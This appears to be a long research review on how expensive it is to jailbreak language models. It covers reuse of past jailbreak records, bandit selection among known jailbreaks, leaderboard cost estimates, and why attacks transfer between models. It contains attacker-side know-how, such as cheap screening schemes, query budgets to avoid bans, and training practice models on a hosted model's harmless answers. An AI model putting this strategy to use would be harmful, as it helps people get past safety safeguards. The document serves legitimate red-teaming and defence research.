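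ReNeLLM and JailExpert differ in many ways besides the records, so a closer test gave JailExpert the records of only one older method and compared it with running that method afresh. On Llama 2 7B, GPTFuzzer used roughly 270 queries per request, by the same arithmetic, and succeeded on 54% of requests. JailExpert, working from records of GPTFuzzer's successes, used about 12 queries per request and succeeded on 42%. On the same model, records from a method called Jailbroken raised the success rate from 43% to 85%, while records from one called CodeChameleon lowered it from 36% to 26%. Reusing old successes takes far fewer queries than searching again, but it sometimes misses answers that a new search would find.

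GPTFuzzer needed fewer queries and succeeded more often on Llama 2 7B when Wang and colleagues replaced its 77 original seeds with 48 templates from its own earlier successes. It was still far less efficient than JailExpert, which suggests that a guide to where each template works helps more than the templates alone.

In the main test, JailExpert attacked the same models that had supplied its records, an advantage nobody has against a newly released model. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with records from only one other model. With records from Llama 2 7B, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 96% to 89%, and the average number of queries rose from about 3.0 to 3.9. On Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 99% with records from GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 91% with the model's own. Attacks often carry over between models, so the records don't have to come from the target.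 However, the models in this test all date from 2023 and early 2024, and using records from that period against a model from 2026 would be a much harder test.

The new requests may not have been very different from the earlier ones either. AdvBench supplied 50 of the 110, and JailbreakBench had taken some of its requests from AdvBench. Wang and colleagues made sure that no request appeared in both sets, but they didn't rule out similar ones.

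JailExpert also worked fairly well with poor records. In two further tests on three models, it used either a small store of records, built from 30% of the test requests, or a store that included failed attempts. Its success rates ranged from 78% to 96%, compared with 91% to 100% with good records. But on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both weakened versions succeeded less often than ReNeLLM, which uses no records.

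### Choosing among known jailbreaks

Someone with a large enough collection of jailbreaks may only need to find out which ones work on the target, rather than develop a new one. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, asked whether a person with no expertise could do this cheaply. They tested 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models, using 9,036 requests for practice and another 1,239 for the final test.

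The obvious method is to try every jailbreak on every request, which takes *nT* queries for *n* jailbreaks and *T* requests. With 70 jailbreaks and 1,000 requests, that is 70,000 queries. If the attacker instead tries one jailbreak per request and learns from the results along the way, 1,000 queries are enough. More generally, trying *c* jailbreaks per request takes *cT* queries, which reduces the total by a factor of *n*/*c*. For the practice requests, Shukla and colleagues needed 9,036 queries per model instead of 632,520.

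Their approach treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler wants to find the best machine without wasting too many coins on the others. In the same way, the program picks a jailbreak, sees whether it worked, and gradually shifts towards the ones that succeed. Mathematicians call the price of learning "regret":

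$$\text{regret} = \text{ASR of the best single jailbreak in hindsight} - \text{ASR of the learner}$$

With a suitable learning rule, regret shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows.

The jailbreak with the best average across the 15 models worked on 73% of the test requests. The best low-cost learner averaged about 85%, even when its practice requests covered different subjects from the test requests. Its advantage was largest on models with unusual weaknesses. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the learner succeeded 49% of the time, compared with only 6% for that jailbreak. With five different jailbreaks per request, learners averaged as much as 97%, although extra tries raise the success rate of almost any attack.

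Picking jailbreaks at random did about 37 percentage points worse than the best learner, which implies a success rate of roughly 50%. Plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded 44% of the time, so the collection helped very little without knowledge of which jailbreaks to pick. When Shukla and colleagues kept only the ten worst jailbreaks, random choice dropped to about 20%, so an attacker would have done better to ask directly. Several learners still succeeded around 50% of the time with those ten.

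A 44% success rate for plain requests also means the test was fairly easy. Many of the models are small, and some of the requests may not be very harmful. When annotators rated 120 similar requests, 15% of their ratings were "not harmful". The differences between ways of choosing are more informative here than the high success rates.

The 70-fold saving is also measured against an attacker who tries each jailbreak 9,036 times, far more than needed to find a good one. With the learner's budget of 9,036 queries, an attacker could try each jailbreak on 129 requests, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Shukla and colleagues show this method failing badly on Llama 3.1 70B, where it picked a jailbreak that worked on 5.1% of the final requests, while the learner reached 67.2%. But they had deliberately ordered the practice requests to favour the wrong jailbreak. An attacker who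 shuffled the requests first would almost never get such a poor result.

The two-stage screening that Timm and colleagues describe would probably need fewer queries than either method. Testing all 70 jailbreaks on 8 requests takes 560 queries. In Shukla and colleagues' tests, 16 of the 70 worked at least 60% of the time on average. If those 16 passed the screen, testing each on 95 more requests would bring the total to 2,080 queries. The bandit method's mathematical guarantee, which holds for any order of results, might matter more against a company that patches its model while the attacker is still testing.

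### Who pays for the collection?

An attacker who has to build a collection alone may save no computing time. LeVi and colleagues are unusual in including this preparation in their figures. Preparing their 25 strings took about 3.75 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). After that, each request took 0.0068 hours on average, compared with 0.064 from a cold start. For 500 requests, they put the total at 7.15 GPU-hours with the collection and 32 without it. On these figures, using the collection takes less time overall after about 66 requests.

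That estimate understates the compute a cold start needs because it averages only the successful searches. Half of the cold searches failed, and each failure used all 500 steps. Including them raises the average from 212 steps to about 356 and the total for 500 requests from 32 GPU-hours to about 53. The collection then saves compute overall after about 38 requests, so someone who wants only a handful of answers would still use less compute without it.

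Wang and colleagues don't count the queries used to build JailExpert's records in its score, but their other results allow a rough estimate. If the four older methods used as many queries on each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as they did in the main test, building the records would have taken about 25,000 queries per model, nearly 90% of them by GPTFuzzer. JailExpert saves around 4.4 queries per request compared with ReNeLLM, so an attacker working alone would need about 5,700 requests to save as many queries as the records took to build. A smaller set of records built without GPTFuzzer would need only about 700 requests, if it worked equally well.

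Somebody else has already done and published much of the work that a warm start saves, so an attacker who downloads the records doesn't have to repeat it. The 70 jailbreaks in Shukla and colleagues' study were already known, so an attacker could collect them with little effort. Finding out how well they work takes a lot of computing, and Shukla and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole study would take about 107,000 GPU-hours. They point out, however, that an attacker could use the results of published evaluations instead of running practice queries. They have released their code but give the test requests only to people they approve.

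### Would the savings survive real safeguards?

Most of the evidence comes from older models. LeVi and colleagues got their clearest results on Llama 2 (2023). Hsu and colleagues saw the largest effect on Llama 3 (2024), and JailExpert's newest targets are also from 2024. Shukla and colleagues used more recent models, up to GPT-OSS-120B, but ran them without the filters and account checks that protect a hosted service.

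Wang and colleagues tested JailExpert against some outer defenses, one at a time. A filter that looks for unnatural text made almost no difference. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, cut JailExpert's success rate from 95.5% to 62.4% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 76.4% to 55.8% on GPT-4. The experiment didn't include account bans.

The savings from GCG are even harder to apply to a hosted model, because the attacker can't see inside it and has to rely on a jailbreak developed on a downloaded model also working on the hosted one. LeVi and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with strings developed on Llama 2. Across eight open-weight models, including Llama 2 itself, the strings succeeded on an average of 54.6% of requests when the search started cold and 79.5% when it started from selected old strings. This suggests that part of the benefit transfers to other models, at least when they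 have no extra filters.

xAI's Grok was the only hosted model with current-style protection in any of these studies. Shukla and colleagues had their program learn preferences on Llama 3.1 8B and then applied them to Grok, where 21% of requests succeeded. They describe the test as preliminary, and the results changed with the model's settings and the time of day. They give no success rate for randomly chosen jailbreaks on Grok, so the 21% isn't evidence that the learning saved any work.

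Fewer queries should also mean fewer banned accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that every query carries a 1% risk of a ban. An attacker who needs 12 queries, as JailExpert did with GPTFuzzer's records, would keep the account 89% of the time, compared with 7% for one who needs GPTFuzzer's 270. Wang and colleagues argue for measuring success per query for a similar reason, since they expect companies to respond to failed attempts with stricter checks.

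A warm start only helps if the old material still gets past the filters. To find out whether it beats a cold start, researchers would have to test both against a hosted model with all its safeguards switched on. None of these five studies did that, though Timm and colleagues come closer by comparing random and expert search on current models.

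## What does it cost to break a current model?

In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The prices come from the AI Security Leaderboard, which Timm and colleagues built at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. These warm-start prices cover API fees for an attacker who already has known techniques and a program to combine them.

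### How the test worked

The test used 67 primitives, most of them adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request and can run alone. Another 21 strengthen an attack without carrying the request, 17 change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Together they allow more than 100 million combinations.

Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of these. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together the other 500. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the red-teamer could not rely on one favourite strategy.

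Testing every combination on all 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million queries. Timm and colleagues instead filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%. The first stage removes few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it.

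The models rarely answered these requests without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times in plain form. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. This makes the test much harder than the one by Shukla and colleagues, in which plain requests succeeded 44% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost, random search | Modelled cost per domain |
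|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The modelled costs for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Their providers blocked between 81% and 100% of plain biology requests before the model could reply, but Google blocked none of the plain requests about explosives or hacking. Anthropic blocked every plain request in all five domains. Other defences can also work. OpenAI let through nearly all the plain chemistry requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

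Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard report, discusses the gap in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He attributes it partly to every company having started with biology, since safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks it is easier to define what counts as dangerous in biology than in chemistry, where dangerous material has more legitimate uses.

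### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 average is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the whole search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. It also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which overstates the result. The $58 is an average that counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and most of those from the random search worked in only one.

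An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled the cost for the budget-conscious attacker described earlier, who screens each candidate on eight requests, gives the promising ones 95 more and stops at the first success. With their default settings, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\times\,(8 + 95\,\bar{s})\,\times\,\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\,\times\,\frac{N_{\text{ind}}}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

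The first term, *c̄*, is the average price of a query. In the second term, *s̄* is the share of candidates that pass the quick screen, so the bracket gives the average number of queries per candidate. In the third, *n* is the number of candidates and *w<sub>v</sub>* is the chance that candidate *v* passes both the screen and the longer test. Dividing *n* by the sum of *w<sub>v</sub>* over all candidates gives the number of candidates the attacker expects to try. The last term raises the cost of the attack when the successful candidates resemble one another.

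In the library example, a reader with a cold start needed about 1,750 messages, or 17.5 for each of 100 candidates. At an invented price of 10 cents a message, the search would cost $175. If the successful candidates were similar enough to count as only half as many separate ideas, the estimated cost would double to $350.

Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two candidates by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number of distinct techniques in the pair. Two candidates that share two of four techniques have an overlap of 0.5. If both are equally good, they count as 2 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 1.33 candidates, and the price rises by half.

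This correction is questionable in a price estimate. If an attacker tries candidates in random order, the average number of tries needed for a first success depends on how many of them work, not on how similar they are. The correction therefore makes the modelled price higher than this attacker would pay on average. It is more useful for judging how exposed a model is, because a company can probably block ten variations on one trick more easily than ten different tricks.

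The dollar figures for single domains are also uncertain. A simple average makes cyber Grok's cheapest domain to break, at $24, but the statistical model's estimate of $206 makes it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the companies is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the statistical model's settings one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

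An attacker who skips the quick screen and gives every candidate the full test would pay five to 11 times as much, or $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. Even a single-request screen provides most of the saving.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost model can only give a lower bound. If each candidate has a chance *p* of being universal, the chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 randomly chosen candidates fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of candidates are universal. Timm and colleagues put a limit of this kind into their cost formula and get a lower bound of $14,200.

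The $14,200 estimate is a lower bound on the average cost of this kind of search, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. Even if only 0.3% of combinations were universal, someone who tried 100 of them would have a 26% chance of finding one. The estimate is also the same for Grok's biology safeguards as for every domain of Fable 5, so it can't be used to rank the safeguards that withstood the search.

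FAR.AI says the cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold. That ratio is between Grok's $58, which is a simple average, and a lower bound from the cost model. If the cost model is used for both, the two strongest models cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok in cyber and at least 139 times as much in chemistry.

### What the prices leave out

Timm and colleagues exclude from their prices the work of collecting and adapting the 67 primitives, writing the program that combines them, preparing the test requests and building the automated judges. They say that, for an attacker without their tools, the prices show only relative difficulty. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine, but finding them is only a small part of the work.

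The software may be getting cheaper to replace. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that a coding agent rebuilt a published attack from a short description for about $3. This isn't an estimate of the cost of copying FAR.AI's toolkit, which is much larger than a single attack.

The prices also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. Resellers make bans cheap to get around, so Gleave suggests that companies require a minimum deposit, which would make each replacement account more expensive without forcing users to prove who they are.

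### What is it worth to know the good techniques?

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini, the rates were 46.2% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 26. Because only 18 random combinations succeeded on Gemini, the true ratio there could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 41.

The expert got these results largely by choosing better primitives. Timm and colleagues measured how much each primitive raised or lowered the success rate in the random search. The five that the expert favoured most relative to random choice all raised it. Five that the expert left out lowered it or made almost no difference. A beginner with a table of the random search results could therefore have made some of the same choices. This fits Shukla and colleagues' finding that a collection helps little unless the attacker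 knows which jailbreaks to pick.

As in the library example, the work of checking limits the saving, so a hit rate 12 times as high reduces the number of queries by less than a factor of 12. If we treat all the successes as if they were in one domain, a random search on Grok takes about 16 candidates in the cost model. Screening them takes at least 127 queries and confirming the success takes 95 more, for a total of at least 222. With the expert's combinations, the attacker needs 1.3 candidates and at most 134 queries. For Gemini, random search takes at least 539 queries, and the expert's combinations take at most 223. The expert's combinations therefore save at least about 40% of the queries on Grok and 59% on Gemini. The real saving is probably larger, since some random candidates pass the screen and then fail the longer test.

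The comparison also can't show how much the public collection helped, because both searches started from the same 67 primitives and nobody ran a third search without them. The expert was one person, whose judgement may have come from public material, private testing for FAR.AI or both. Gleave adds that hardly any of the techniques work alone and that people are better than automated search at recognising combinations that will work widely. If he is right, part of the expert's advantage came from knowing which techniques to combine, and a simple list of good techniques would not include that knowledge.

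The expert kept reusing the same ingredients, so the 385 successes on Grok represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues ranked by success rate the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, and the random and expert searches gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly got more successes from weak points that random search had already found. The expert's 500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the same companies' previous models.

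### How long do experts take?

Against the best-defended models, an expert's time may cost more than the queries. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measures difficulty by how long the team takes to break a model. His figures are older than the leaderboard, since he describes work on GPT-5 as recent.

| Comparison | Faster case | Slower case |
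|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two kinds of request to one model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first comparison slightly favors the newer model. Davies's team broke the older one in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but he doesn't say that a known attack helped with the newer one. Part of the roughly fortyfold difference may therefore come from starting with a known attack, and part from better safeguards. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in classifiers and training. In a public competition his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. He also says the team had jailbroken every model it tested.

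Gleave more recently estimated that a determined expert needs weeks to break models from OpenAI or Anthropic. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. At an illustrative $150 an hour, Davies's seven hours would cost about $1,050 and two 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000. FAR.AI's prices exclude this labour, so they mainly reflect what an attacker pays when someone has already worked out the attack.

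### Single answers where no universal jailbreak turns up

An attacker who wants any single harmful answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak. They can write a new wording for each request and keep the ones that work. The library chatbot might resist every all-purpose trick and still reveal a few endings when asked questions tailored to those novels.

Franco (2026) ran this kind of search on Anthropic's models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. He used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybersecurity to insults and misinformation. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks without guidance from a human expert. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

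| Published attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops several prompts at once and drops weak ones | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |

Tree search got harmful answers to 393 of 7,826 requests (5%) to Fable 5, although 1,500 combinations of known techniques had produced no universal jailbreak on the same model. Both results can be true because the tree search wrote separate prompts for each request. An attacker who needed ten particular answers, each with a 5% chance, would get an average of 0.5. An attacker who would accept any of the 393 answers has a much easier task.

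The results also depend on which topics are tested. Tree search succeeded on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests against Fable 5, compared with 11.4% against Opus 4.8. Most of its successes against Fable 5 were on other topics, including misinformation, but the leaderboard tests only weapons and hacking.

Fixed disguises, the closest thing in this study to copying old prompts, almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each model. The tree search is also public, but it adapts its prompts to each reply. Using old code to write new prompts worked far better against these models than reusing old prompts. The search's successes usually came early. On Fable 5, about half came at the first step, although one step can involve several prompts.

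Some of Fable 5's apparent strength in this test comes from empty replies. It replied to only 56% of attempts in the tree search and the persuasive rewriting, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's lower overall success rate is still the better guide to cost, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

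Franco later tested Fable 5.1. The two methods he used on both models succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% of the time against Fable 5. He used a different attacking model for the later tests, which may account for part of the rise. He abandoned a third method against Fable 5.1 because it cost too much. People have not checked a large sample of the judges' verdicts, and the judges disagreed a good deal. Counting only attacks that all five judges called successful would lower Fable 5's rate from 2.7% to 0.8%.

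One narrow jailbreak can still have serious consequences. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a few known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, 2026, three days after the public release, the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that access returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

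Attackers can also get single answers from newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would mean about a 50% chance of at least one success in 24 attempts. These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because an attack that works on one request may not work on any other.

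In Gray Swan's public competition that month, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or about once in 36 attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% (roughly one in 330 attempts) on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% (roughly one in nine) on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Are the answers any use?

A jailbreak may get a model to reply but produce a bad answer. Nikolić and colleagues called this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. They trained a model to refuse maths questions so that they could check jailbroken answers against the correct ones. The Cognitive Revolution reports that some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%. A high jailbreak tax would make an attack take more work, because the attacker would have to find the errors or ask again.

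The tax is much smaller for stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, measured the tax as the share of normal accuracy that a model loses:

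$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, by 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and weaker models often failed to decode it. Jailbreaks that added more text to the request also tended to reduce accuracy more.

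The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. The loss may be larger still on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on an agentic task. But OpenAI's best automated jailbreak caused almost no loss in GPT-5.6's performance on the CyberGym hacking tasks. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak, and defenders can't rely on a jailbreak to make a model less capable.

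The strongest attack in the study by Zhu and colleagues is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a dynamic attack from the UK AI Security Institute. It got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier on three models, all older than Fable 5, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. FAR.AI left this and other dynamic attacks out of the leaderboard, so the finding of no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to static attacks.

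The judges used by Timm and colleagues checked whether each reply complied with the request, was relevant and covered at least half of a list of harmful points that a good answer might contain. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. The lists came from answers by a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A successful reply from Grok or Gemini therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but an attacker might have got much of the same content from DeepSeek without paying for the search.

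## Why does an attack made for one model work on another?

An attacker can practise on a downloaded model, where nobody can ban their account, and then try the finished jailbreak on a hosted one. This depends on transfer, which means that an attack works on a model it wasn't made for. In the library example, the reader works out a wording on a chatbot at home and then takes it to the library. Transfer is common, but it often fails against models with thorough safety training. Attacks in ordinary language tend to transfer better than strings of gibberish.

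### The 2023 claim

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the attack that adds a short machine-made string to a request, and reported that the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. They developed the strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent them to five hosted models.

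| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two strings made on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures come from the most lenient counting. The bottom row counts an attack as successful if any of four strings worked, and PaLM 2 had eight chances to give a harmful reply each time. Even in the original results, the strings barely transferred to Claude 2.

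Zou and colleagues suspected that the strings worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. They also noticed that a longer search could make transfer worse. In a 500-step run, success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, which suggests that the string was becoming too specific to the models used to make it.

### The retest

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise on 13 open-weight models. They made strings on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and measured how much each string added to the success of the plain request:

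$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with string}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

The average gain was close to zero on six of the models, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. The strings did transfer to some other models, such as Koala 7B, but they didn't transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models. They often failed even on the model they were made on. Strings made on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only four percentage points.

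Meade and colleagues think the difference comes from how developers trained the models. The six resistant models went through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Most of the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate example replies, including refusals. To test this explanation, Meade and colleagues trained an unprotected version of Llama 2 on replies from the protected version. The copy refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the original. But after 100 steps of GCG, the attack's success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and had not risen on the original.

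Preference optimisation can't fully explain why some models resist transferred attacks. A very small model that Meade and colleagues trained this way was as easy to jailbreak as the version trained by imitation, while OpenChat 3.5 resisted most transferred strings without any preference optimisation. Developers had also used human attackers to test several of the resistant models extensively, so the apparent effect of the training method may partly reflect how much effort went into safety.

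With the original set-up, Meade and colleagues got similar success rates on four open-weight models and reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their retest therefore doesn't show that the 2023 results were wrong. They reached a different conclusion mainly because they tried more models with serious safety training. Their longer searches, averaging about 1,730 steps, might have fitted the strings too closely to the source models, but strings from 500-step searches didn't transfer to Llama 2 either.

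*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that strings found by GCG often fail on other models partly because GCG looks for a string that makes the model open its reply with an exact sentence chosen in advance. A model that complies would often phrase or format its answer differently, so the string has to force an unnatural opening, and a string that does this on one model may not do it on another. Relaxing this requirement raised the average success rate of strings made on Llama 3 8B from 18.4% to 50.3% across seven other models. Most of the improvement came on easy targets. Success rose from 17.8% to 88.2% on Vicuna, but only from 5.8% to 13.5% on GPT-4 and from 0.3% to 10.7% on Gemma.

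### What two models need to share

An attack can only transfer if it takes a form that both models accept. Any language model can read a text prompt, but an attack that changes one model's internal activity may not work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this for a simple case where two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. An attack on the shared input works on both networks, but an attack on one network's internal activity may not work on the other. The paper also describes attacks on language models' internal activity that worked on the targeted model but failed on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* extends this account to images, which each model converts into its own internal format. That would explain why image jailbreaks rarely transfer, although text ones often do.

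A shared form doesn't guarantee transfer, as the failures on Llama 2 show. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compares 33 jailbreaks across 20 open-weight models and finds that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer the more strongly it works on the source model and the more similar the two models' internal representations are.

The similarity score comes from the models' internal activity at one layer as they process harmless prompts. For each prompt, this activity is a list of numbers. Measures of this kind generally compare how the models arrange a set of prompts rather than subtracting one list from the other, because the lists may differ in length and the same position in each need not mean the same thing. Two chatbots are alike in this sense if both place a question about Agatha Christie near one about Dorothy Sayers and far from one about plumbing. Because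 the prompts are harmless, the score reflects how the models represent language in general, and not just whether they learned to refuse the same things.

A correlation between similarity and transfer could have another cause, such as two companies training on the same data. The study therefore deliberately made pairs of models more similar through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". In three pairs, the student was trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to keep its safeguards in place, on its own refusals of harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

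In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, a large change given that few of the original pairs scored above 0.5. Jailbreaks that worked on the student, both existing ones and new strings made on it, then transferred to the teacher more often than before.

The experiment is good evidence that attacks can transfer between models that don't share safety training. It is weaker evidence that similarity causes the transfer, because distillation also changes the student model's writing style and knowledge. Transfer also didn't quite track similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. The result makes the 2023 guess about Vicuna more plausible, since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies in much the same way. It also suggests that an attacker could build a better practice model by training it on a hosted model's answers to only harmless questions, which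 are unlikely to get an account banned.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at what a strong attack does inside a model. They made 10,000 GCG strings on each of two small models and measured how far each string moved the model's activity away from the direction associated with refusal:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{plain}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{string}}, v\rangle$$

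Here *v* is the refusal direction, *a* is the model's activity with or without the string, and the angle brackets measure how far the activity points along *v*. Strings with a larger push transferred more often, as did strings that moved the activity further at right angles to the refusal direction. Similarity between the new request and the one the string was made for had little effect. This fits the earlier finding that GCG strings for different requests share a compliance direction.

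### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Newer models differ from older ones in ability as well as safety training. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write jailbreaks for other language models, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the attacking models' safety training so that none would refuse. For each pair, they ran up to four published attack methods on 50 harmful requests, allowed up to 25 tries per request and kept the best result.

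They measured ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. The capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's. A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The typical relationship across the targets was

$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79$$

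which gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose one model scores 50% on the exam and another scores 80%. On this formula, the stronger model would break the weaker one on about 83% of requests, and the weaker would break the stronger on about 4%. Two equally capable models would succeed against each other about 31% of the time.

A curve based only on attacks on Qwen2.5 models also predicted results fairly well for closed models from OpenAI and Google. The clear exceptions were four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which may also have made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

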